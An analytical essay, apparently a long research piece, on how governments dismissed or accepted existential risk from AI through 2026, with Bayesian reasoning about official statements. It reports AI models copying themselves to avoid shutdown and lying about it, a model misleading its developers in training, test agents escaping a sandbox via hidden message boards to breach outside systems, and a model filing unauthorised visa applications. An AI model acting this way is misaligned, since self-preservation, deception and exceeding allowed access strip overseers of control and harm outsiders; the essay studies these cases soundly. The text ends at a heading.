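Two sets of experiments had come out in December 2024. In one, the testing organisation Apollo Research gave models a fictional scenario in which they were about to be shut down. Some of the best models, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to a new server. When the researchers asked why, the models sometimes lied, and often stuck to the lie under further questioning. In the other, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research found that a version of Claude strategically misled its developers during training.

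These experiments are evidence of what models tend to do in certain situations, but they are little evidence of whether a model could do these things without being stopped. The attempts at copying failed, and the researchers had invented the scenario to find out whether such behaviour was possible at all. A model might also be imitating stories about rebellious machines from its training data, though it could still copy itself for that reason.

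Bouverot's statement that there was "no evidence" was therefore right only if she meant that nobody had shown an AI system escaping human control in the real world. That would not justify leaving the subject off the agenda altogether, because the organisers would still have had a reason to discuss the experiments. She needed the stronger claim, which was false, that nothing published should make a reasonable person more worried.

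### The escape of July 2026

The most important later evidence is an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 the company announced that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already traced the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it.

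The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). They still reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also entered an account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

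Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings OpenAI received, based on the company's own technical report. Around the end of May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents going online when they were not allowed to, and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

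Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, had reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The AI systems had left the environment people meant to keep them in and had done things to outsiders that nobody had authorised. They had escaped in the everyday sense, but loss of control, as the term is used here, also requires that people cannot regain control, and they regained it within days. The incident refutes Bouverot's claim if someone repeats it in 2026, but not what she said about early 2025, when the models involved did not exist.

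The incident is also weak evidence that AI systems want to escape. The agents were in a security test, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned task. This is consistent with Sacks's view that models do not set their own objectives, though the agents organised themselves in ways their developers had not planned.

Some experts doubt the catastrophic scenarios because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Monitoring at OpenAI raised an alarm nearly two weeks before the attack, but staff let the test continue. For existential risk, their response is the most worrying detail. A more capable system might leave fewer traces, and people would have less time to correct such a mistake.

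This incident is still very far from human extinction. A system that threatened humanity would have to keep running where people could not shut it down, withstand a determined response from companies and governments, and gain enough power over the physical world to do permanent harm. Most of these agents' actions failed, and their target used its own AI to find them. The incident is evidence that containment can fail and that AI agents can break into real systems, which are early steps in many accounts of how people might lose control of AI. It provides hardly any evidence about the later steps.

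### The Lords' probabilities

The Lords committee published its forecast on 2 February 2024, so the three years it covers end in early February 2027. No existential disaster had happened by December 2026, so the committee's "almost certain" forecast will very probably prove correct.

The committee's forecast that AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the same period also looks right, since no known event has come close. Its forecasts about smaller harms were even more accurate. It expected language models to make existing kinds of crime easier at first, with minor to moderate effects, and did not expect new kinds of danger within three years. In November 2026 the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster, which is almost exactly what the committee had predicted.

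The committee also cited a British government assessment that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. That prediction was also right, but only narrowly, since Mythos Preview completed its simulated attack in April 2026.

Some of the reasons for the ten-year forecast have weakened. The committee wrote that the self-directed hacking agents it feared did not seem to exist yet, but that sudden leaps were possible. Within the three-year period, AI agents had broken into a real company over several days, although with fairly crude methods and many failures. The committee had also relied on Stuart Russell's testimony that current systems could not make and carry out long-term plans. Working through a hardened network for five hours takes considerable planning, but still far less than the months or years of planning that a system would probably need to overcome human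 resistance.

The NCSC now expects one danger sooner than the committee did. Its chief warned in November 2026 that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). An attack on a power grid could be catastrophic without being existential, so this forecast and the Lords' ten-year forecast could both come true. But someone who accepted the committee's reasoning in 2024 should now be less confident in its conclusion, because it relied on AI lacking certain abilities, and AI now has two of them to some degree.

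When the House of Lords debated the report in November 2024, one peer objected that three years was too short a horizon to offer much reassurance (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). The objection is fair, although the committee had also looked ten years ahead and acknowledged that it was less confident about that period.

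### Why a true forecast can teach so little

Nearly three years without an AI catastrophe support the sceptics only very slightly, because most of the people who were worried also expected no catastrophe in that time.

If a sceptic in February 2024 put the chance of an existential disaster within three years at one in 10,000, and a pessimist put it at one in 50, they gave humanity a 99.99% and a 98% chance of avoiding one. An observer who initially thought each equally likely to be right should, after three years without a disaster, believe the sceptic with a probability of about 50.5%, a shift of only half a percentage point. If the pessimist had expected the danger to begin only in the 2030s, the observer's view should not have changed at all.

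Better evidence comes from smaller events that the two sides would have predicted differently. The events of summer 2026 should have surprised sceptics who expected containment to hold. The AI-assisted attacks that autumn were fairly ordinary, which should have surprised pessimists who expected such attacks to cause a catastrophe as soon as models could hack well.

The commission's statement that today's AI will not end humanity has a similar weakness. It was true in March 2024 and would also have been true of the AI available in December 2026, but it would have been true in 2024 even if AI went on to destroy humanity in 2040.

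The AI of 2024 was safe mainly because it could do little on its own, and this is the property that has changed fastest. If the AI Security Institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it could truthfully have reported that the model failed every attempt. Anyone who concluded from this that AI could not break into a hardened network would have been wrong as soon as GPT-6 Astra arrived.

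## What sceptical governments did as models grew more capable in 2026

The American government is the best available test of whether official scepticism changes with the evidence. Throughout 2025 and 2026, Donald Trump was president, and his officials wanted to beat China and dealt with the same few companies, while the models became far more capable. The comparison is imperfect because other things changed too. David Sacks, who had argued that the "doomers" were wrong, left his post as the White House's AI czar. Congressional elections were due in November 2026, and voters were growing more worried about AI.

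### From Claude Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one of the British government's simulated attacks, and said it was too dangerous for public release. Mythos helped inspire a draft executive order on AI safety, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but dropped it a few hours beforehand. He said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (quoted in a newsletter post, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway, 2026). Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

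Twelve days later Trump privately signed an order nearly identical to a draft leaked in May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). BGR found only two notable differences. The more important one is how long the government may examine a model before the developer shares it with other partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows up to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to JD Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

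Under the full text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access for up to 30 days, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" get the model next. Early access is voluntary, and Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence.

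The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was unusually good at deceiving its developers or designing pathogens unless the model was also strong at hacking. It is narrower than Biden's threshold and narrower than the list of dangers in Trump's own Action Plan. Trump's June order mentioned "new national security considerations" but not AI systems acting outside human direction. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still praised him for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

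The order brought in the intelligence agencies and set a timetable, but the Action Plan had already called for testing frontier models before release. Cameron therefore slightly overstates the change in calling the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also slightly overstates it in describing the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such testing.

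### Export controls and confidential tests

Within weeks the White House, which had called Biden's reporting rules too burdensome, went well beyond the voluntary scheme. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models over possible security concerns, which stopped the company from releasing its new product. In late June it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes both interventions, summarising reporting by Politico. The White House then lifted part of the ban on Anthropic but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why.

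Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the result was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". He blamed earlier "dismissiveness of the risks", which in his view had left the government without preparation or expert staff. Khan had political reasons to say this and overstated it, since the testing institute had survived the cuts of 2025. But he was right that dismissing the risks can do harm, whether or not AI could cause extinction, because officials who have not planned for a problem may do nothing for a long time and then overreact. Industry representatives also wanted a formal process, but were wary of pressing for one in case the White House responded with more controls.

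The June order gave agencies until about 1 August to design the testing scheme. On 7 August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that a new process was emerging but many of its details were confidential. There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them. But the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the government tests for anything besides hacking, such as whether a model resists being shut down. Officials may be taking loss of control more seriously in private than in public, or ignoring it.

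### Trump calls extinction by AI a hoax

Trump made his most explicit statements about existential risk in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable".

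When reporters asked Trump about his concerns on 10 September, he said of human extinction, "No, I don't have any," according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). He was worried about losing the race with China, which he thought the United States led by about a year. Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). On 14 September he wrote on his social network that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX".

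This is the plainest case so far of an official discounting the risk. In 2025 the administration had mostly left the subject out, but Trump now treated the risk as negligible. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), a Reuters report, says he compared these fears with "all the other hoaxes", including the investigation into his campaign's ties to Russia and his impeachment over Ukraine. He was putting a technical forecast in the same category as accusations by his political opponents. He thought the only guardrail necessary was a strong and smart president, and in the quoted posts he gave no reason to think that people would keep control of very capable AI.

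Trump was contradicting the heads of leading AI companies, among others. Dario Amodei had called on 12 September for companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. Trump asked why AI firms wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Later that month he abruptly ended a press session when a reporter began to challenge the hoax claim, according to *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026).

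### The dispute over British testing

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

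A short delay makes sense if officials fear that someone will use a model to attack American networks before anyone has fixed their weaknesses. It makes much less sense if they fear losing control of the model itself, because they would want the most experienced testers to examine it as early as possible. The request therefore fits a government that saw frontier models mainly as weapons. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

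### An accord on "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax post, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. During training and use, a company should monitor its models' abilities and "alignment", which roughly means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the results and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

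The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Trump thus signed a document that treated misbehaving models as a real problem, two weeks after dismissing the idea of AI taking over the world. These positions are compatible because a model can misbehave without threatening humanity, but the agreement is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that he was the only guardrail needed.

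The accord created no legal duties. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, and that Vance spoke that day in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers sets a point at which a company must stop developing a model. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 had gone further, at least on paper.

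Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. The choice is ironic because many researchers fear superintelligence, their term for machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field.

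Jason Blazakis argued in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) that Trump had entered the debate over whether AI will lead to utopia or disaster. Trump may not have meant to. He called the new term "more accurate" and threatened to treat people who refused to use it as the enemy, which sounds more like branding than a forecast. The name could still make the risk harder to discuss. If "super intelligence" officially covers all AI, including spam filters, federal scientists will need another term for a machine that could outwit everyone.

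### The task force and the testing institute

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to deal with AI's security risks while keeping the United States competitive. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became its chair. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency was not part of it.

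Four days later Anthropic told the State Department that, during testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. On 9 October the task force declared that AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force named no penalty for companies that fail to comply. The declaration was still a considerable change for a government that had ended Biden's reporting requirement on its first day.

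The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that it also agreed to commission a report from the president's council of science advisers. The advisers will look at cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, at biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and at "model control and accountability". If they publish their reasoning, this could be the assessment that was missing in 2025. The phrase "model control" is promising but vague, because it could cover whether people can shut down a system that resists, or only which employees have access to it.

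The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to disclose attacks carried out with AI. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the law behind the sharing of such information was due to expire in December.

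By then the Commerce Department's testing institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said this raised concerns about the institute's independence. Those concerns are reasonable, since testers who answer to the president's staff may find it harder to publish a result that contradicts him. But the White House might also have wanted the test results sooner because it had begun to take them seriously, and the arrangement alone does not show its motive.

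### Which dangers American officials now accept

| Action in 2026 | Danger it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Hacking and other threats to national security | Voluntary for developers |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June | Possible security concerns, not fully explained | Binding |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | Not stated in detail | Pressure on the company |
| Accord of 29 September | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, alignment, unintended access to systems | Voluntary |
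| Incident reporting, 9 October | Security incidents involving models | Called mandatory, with no stated penalty |
| Risk report commissioned on 15 October | Infrastructure, biosecurity, model control | Advice only |

None of these measures commits the government to the view that AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it, and the president rejects that view outright. The administration accepts that models can help people attack computer networks. Since the autumn it has also accepted that a model can do things its developers did not authorise, which goes beyond the 2025 documents.

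An official can coherently accept the smaller dangers and reject the largest one if he has some reason to think that people will always be able to recover from a failure, for example because they will detect it early or can switch off the computers a misbehaving system depends on. Trump gave no such reason in September, and neither the June order nor the accord contains one.

The measures could still reduce existential risk as a side effect. An AI system that escaped its developers would probably need to be good at hacking, so tests of hacking ability might identify the most worrying models. Outside auditors who look for unintended behaviour might find signs of deception.

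### France's evaluation institute

France provides much weaker evidence about whether a sceptical government changes its mind. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, the French government announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA). It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of government data experts. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer it.

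This design fits the French commission's preference for using existing bodies rather than creating a single central office. INESIA has no separate legal status, and its members keep their other duties. Its tasks are to analyse systemic risks to national security, support AI regulation, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Its name gives little indication of its priorities, because *sécurité* can mean both "safety" and "security".

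INESIA, the French testing body, predates all the models of 2026, so it cannot be a response to them. Its founding coincided with the summit at which the organisers, also French, left loss of control off the agenda. Ministers evidently saw no conflict between creating the institute and discounting existential risk, so its existence is not evidence that they had come to accept the risk.

European law may have led French developers to assess the risk of losing control of AI without the French government changing its view. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess, and the French company Mistral signed it. The European Commission, not the French government, supervises those duties.

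In September 2026, as international concern grew, a French diplomatic source told Reuters that the UN Security Council would hold a meeting on AI the following week. France is a permanent member of the council, so this suggests that its diplomats regarded AI as a matter of international security. It is not evidence of which dangers they had in mind, or that they accepted AI could end humanity. These few steps are not enough to establish whether France's position has changed since the summit.

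### Did American policy follow the evidence?

The timing of the American measures suggests that evidence influenced them. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and officials had a draft order within weeks. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications on 8 October, and the task force demanded incident reports the next day. The measures also focused on hacking, the ability that tests had demonstrated most clearly.

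But the administration could act on this evidence without changing its principles, because its testers already had instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and by June 2026 hacking by AI had become easy to demonstrate. The June order is therefore good evidence that this government reacts to dangers it can see, but not that it will prepare for others.

Trump became harsher in public about fears of extinction from AI in the same months that his government was learning that models could escape from tests. Evidence is a poor explanation for the word "hoax", because the Hugging Face incident left room for scepticism about extinction but gave no grounds for calling the fear a fabrication.

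Rivalry with China explains much of what he said. He gave America's lead as his reason for dropping the May draft, and he answered a question about extinction by talking about the race. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that an administration that treats technological primacy as a matter of national security can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. Export controls on Anthropic's models also fit this reading. But rivalry does not explain the timing, because it was just as strong in 2025, when the White House took it as a reason to leave companies alone. It is also an odd reason to hold back GPT-5.6, since delaying an American product could reduce the country's lead.

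Trump also claimed that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. The day before, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned that AI endangered Chinese national security and named Claude Mythos among his concerns. His warning suggests that the two governments feared some of the same AI abilities. It does not mean that China would agree to slow down, because Chen was worried about what foreign powers might do with such models.

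Public opinion and the elections explain the autumn better than the spring. Reuters described a growing backlash from voters who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and a majority of Americans opposed the data centres that Trump had made central to his economic plans. The accord, the task force and the reporting requirement all came in the five weeks before the vote on 3 November. However, Trump signed the June order in private and called voters' fears a hoax seven weeks before the election, which is hardly what one would expect from a president who wanted credit from worried voters. The task force also continued after the vote, though only a month of evidence is available so far.

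Companies' wishes can explain some of the details. The government's early access shrank from 90 days to 30 after Sacks reportedly objected, and a voluntary accord suits firms that want to avoid a law. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had asked for no rules based on "speculative fear". But companies did not want export controls or officials choosing their customers. PYMNTS reported that by late June some people in the industry missed Biden's approach. And in September the president was more dismissive of the danger than the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so he cannot have got the idea from their lobbying.

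I think the evidence about hacking explains why the administration acted when it did, while rivalry with China and pressure from industry kept most of the measures voluntary. Trump's statements about extinction seem to have had separate causes, mainly his wish to win the AI race and his habit of treating criticism as a plot. The science advisers' report will be a harder test than anything in 2026, because the president has already stated his conclusion about one of its subjects, "model control".

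## How much a government's dismissal should lower an estimate of the risk

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI, so they may reasonably give some weight to what governments conclude. When a national commission answers "no" to the question of whether people should be afraid, or a president calls the fear of extinction a hoax, that is some evidence that the risk is low. But it is evidence only to the extent that officials would be more likely to say it if the risk were low than if it were high. If a government would have dismissed the danger in either case, its dismissal should not change the estimate.

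### A worked example

The likelihood ratio of a dismissal is the probability that a government body would dismiss the risk if it were low, divided by the probability that it would do so if the risk were high.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that existential risk from AI is high and a 90% chance that it is low. A government body with a strong stake in the AI industry then dismisses the risk. The reader believes that such a body would do this in 80% of cases where the risk is low and in 60% of cases where it is high. In 1,000 imagined cases, the risk is high in 100, and the body dismisses it in 60 of them. The risk is low in the other 900, and the body dismisses it in 720. The risk is therefore high in 60 of the 780 dismissals, so the reader's estimate should fall from 10% to about 7.7%.

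A reader might start with a 10% estimate that the risk is high. If a disinterested body would dismiss the risk in 70% of cases where it is low and 20% of cases where it is high, then in 1,000 cases it would make 630 correct dismissals and 20 mistaken ones. A dismissal should therefore lower the reader's estimate to about 3.1%.

Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 9 to 1 against a high risk. The interested body's ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, which makes the odds 12 to 1. The disinterested body's ratio is 3.5, which makes them 31.5 to 1.

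The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between how often a body dismisses low risks and how often it dismisses high ones. A body that dismissed low risks 8% of the time and high ones 6% of the time would provide exactly as much evidence as the first one did. In the example, the dismissal still lowered the estimate by more than two percentage points despite the conflict of interest, so it would be a mistake to ignore it completely, as people sometimes do when they discover such a conflict. Treating an official denial as a sign of a cover-up makes sense only if officials deny real dangers more often than imaginary ones.

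These percentages are the chance that the risk is high, not the chance of disaster. If "high" meant a 50% chance of disaster and "low" meant almost none, the interested body's dismissal would lower the chance of disaster from 5% to about 3.8%.

Nobody knows the real rates, but one way to guess them is to ask whether the officials would have said the same thing if they had alarming evidence. Trump called extinction by AI a hoax two months after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, so the ratio for his statement is probably close to 1. The ratio for the French commission's claim about today's AI is also close to 1, since people worried about future systems accepted that claim too. The Lords committee's ten-year forecast deserves more weight because it relied partly on a specific weakness of AI.

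### Why interested speakers convey less

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it carries no direct penalty and the receiver cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that, under certain assumptions, messages are more informative when the interests of the sender and receiver are more closely aligned.

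This example adapts a numerical one from Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of MIT course notes, to a minister telling the public about a danger. Suppose the danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants a level of caution equal to the danger. The minister knows the danger and wants 0.1 less caution than the public does. The minister cannot credibly announce the exact figure, because if people believed such announcements, the minister would understate the danger, and people would learn to correct for that.

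The minister can still credibly say "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.7. The public responds to "low" with a caution of 0.35, the average danger between 0 and 0.7, and to "high" with 0.85. A minister who knows that the danger is exactly 0.7 wants a caution of 0.6. Both responses miss that by 0.25, so the minister has no reason to prefer either message. The minister prefers to say "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above.

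In this example "low" covers 70% of the scale, including some serious dangers. If the minister wanted 0.25 less caution than the public, the dividing line would reach 1 and the minister would say "low" however serious the danger was. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so an estimate of 10% would stay at 10%.

In practice, listeners seem to allow for bias, but not completely. In an experiment described in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, people discounted advice that favoured what a biased expert wanted, but the advice could still persuade them.

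The theory fits governments and AI imperfectly. It assumes that the sender knows the truth, but no government knows how dangerous future AI will be. Officials may also sincerely believe whatever suits them. Ministers would die in an extinction too, so on this subject their interests are closer to the public's than those of a factory owner who pollutes somebody else's river. That is a good reason to give their views some weight. However, investment in data centres can help a minister before the next election, while a disaster might come long after they have left office.

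Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of this research, explain that a listener can sometimes learn the whole truth by setting biased advisers against each other, although some of these results depend on implausible assumptions about how the listener reacts to disagreement. In practice, it helps to look for points on which bodies with opposite motives agree. The French commission and the British officials both judged that the AI of the time could not end humanity, and that judgement is more trustworthy than what either of them concluded about priorities.

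### Silence and reasoned findings

Silence is weaker evidence than a dismissal, because officials can choose not to mention extinction regardless of what they believe about it. To use invented numbers again, if a government would stay silent in 90% of cases where the risk is low and 80% of cases where it is high, its silence lowers an estimate of 10% only to about 9%.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. In such situations, a listener should ask what evidence the speaker would have shown if they had it. A solid study that found loss of control very unlikely would have helped the Trump administration justify its policy in 2025, but it published none. This suggests it had no such study, although it may never have asked for one. Its silence is therefore even weaker evidence of a low risk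 than the 9% example implies.

A finding carries more weight when it comes with reasons, because it is harder to write good reasons for a false conclusion than to assert it, and because other people can check the reasons. Someone who has checked them should rely mostly on the reasons. The Lords committee based its forecast partly on Stuart Russell's testimony about planning, so a reader who has already taken that testimony into account should not also give the forecast full weight.

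### When several bodies are nearly one

Suppose five interested bodies all dismiss the risk, each with the ratio of 1.33 from the first example. If they reached their views independently, the ratio applies five times and lowers the estimate from 10% to about 2.6%. If four of them copied the first, it applies only once, and the estimate falls to 7.7%.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, gives a formula for experts who are equally good and equally correlated with one another. N such experts are worth

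N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their judgements once the truth is fixed. Experts who agree only because they are all right do not count as correlated in this sense, but experts who would all make the same mistake do.

With a correlation of 0.5, five bodies count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the estimate falls to about 6.4%. Even a thousand governments would lower it only to about 5.9%, because the equivalent number of independent bodies can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. Kahn designed the formula for experts who give probabilities, so it is only a rough guide to governments that say yes or no. But the general point does not depend on his formula, since Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also found that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller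 number of independent ones.

Opinions can be correlated because they have a common origin. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of several financial consultants who base their advice on the same data. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier research, that shared backgrounds or methods can also cause correlation. The sceptical bodies had several such links. Anne Bouverot helped to lead both the French commission and the Paris summit, so the two should count as little more than one observation. The American orders, statements and plans of 2025 came from a single administration, and the later ones cited the earlier ones.

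The warnings overlap too, since Yoshua Bengio was involved in several of them. The 29 signatories of the Bletchley declaration negotiated a single text, so it does not amount to 29 separate judgements.

### Governments that affirm the risk

The same test applies to governments that say the risk is serious. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and a government institute that tests models has an interest in finding dangers that justify its budget. Suppose a body with such motives would say the risk is serious in 90% of cases where it is high and 70% of cases where it is low. Its warning should then raise a 10% estimate that the risk is high to only 12.5%.

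A warning from a body that would rather dismiss the risk is stronger evidence than a dismissal from it. The interested body in the first example dismisses high risks 60% of the time and low ones 80% of the time. If it issues a warning in all other cases, that warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 18%. For the same reason, the Trump administration's acceptance in autumn 2026 that AI models can do things nobody authorised is better evidence than the president's remarks about a hoax, although what it accepted is a much smaller danger.

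### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976, a strain of influenza that normally infects pigs spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), an account by Neustadt and Fineberg that the US government commissioned, describes what happened next. When scientific advisers met on 10 March, most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. Within three days David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), had called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" in a memorandum. On 15 March, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary wrote that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He was treating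 a small chance as a certainty, although no new evidence had emerged since the advisers met.

President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population against a pandemic that never came. Clinics had vaccinated more than 40 million people by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

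Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that party politics was not the cause and that Ford wanted to protect public health. But one adviser hoped to show the country the value of preventive medicine, and another wanted more recognition for epidemiology. Officials also worried about being blamed if people died while the vaccine stayed in storage. The advisory committee was nominally independent, but Sencer chose its members and chaired it, so its support added little to his own opinion.

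Sencer, who lost his job over the programme, defended it with Millar in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, and pointed out that the programme cost $137 million, far less than a pandemic would have. This is a serious argument, and advisers who put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20% were not proved wrong when none came. But the government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread, as one adviser suggested. The officials' mistake was to treat a possibility as a near certainty and give up the chance to wait.

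### The reassurance over BSE

The British government made the opposite mistake with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease that vets identified in cattle in 1986. In 1989 an expert working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. The government banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food, but kept assuring people that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

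A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But the government had been anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry judged its campaign of reassurance a mistake. Officials had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as established science and had lost sight of his warning. The inquiry also rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had favoured farmers over consumers. Sincere officials can therefore give false reassurance without any pressure from industry.

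In both cases the experts' uncertainty disappeared as their advice passed to ministers and the public, much as the French commission left its call for vigilance out of its executive summary.

### Why two cases give no base rate

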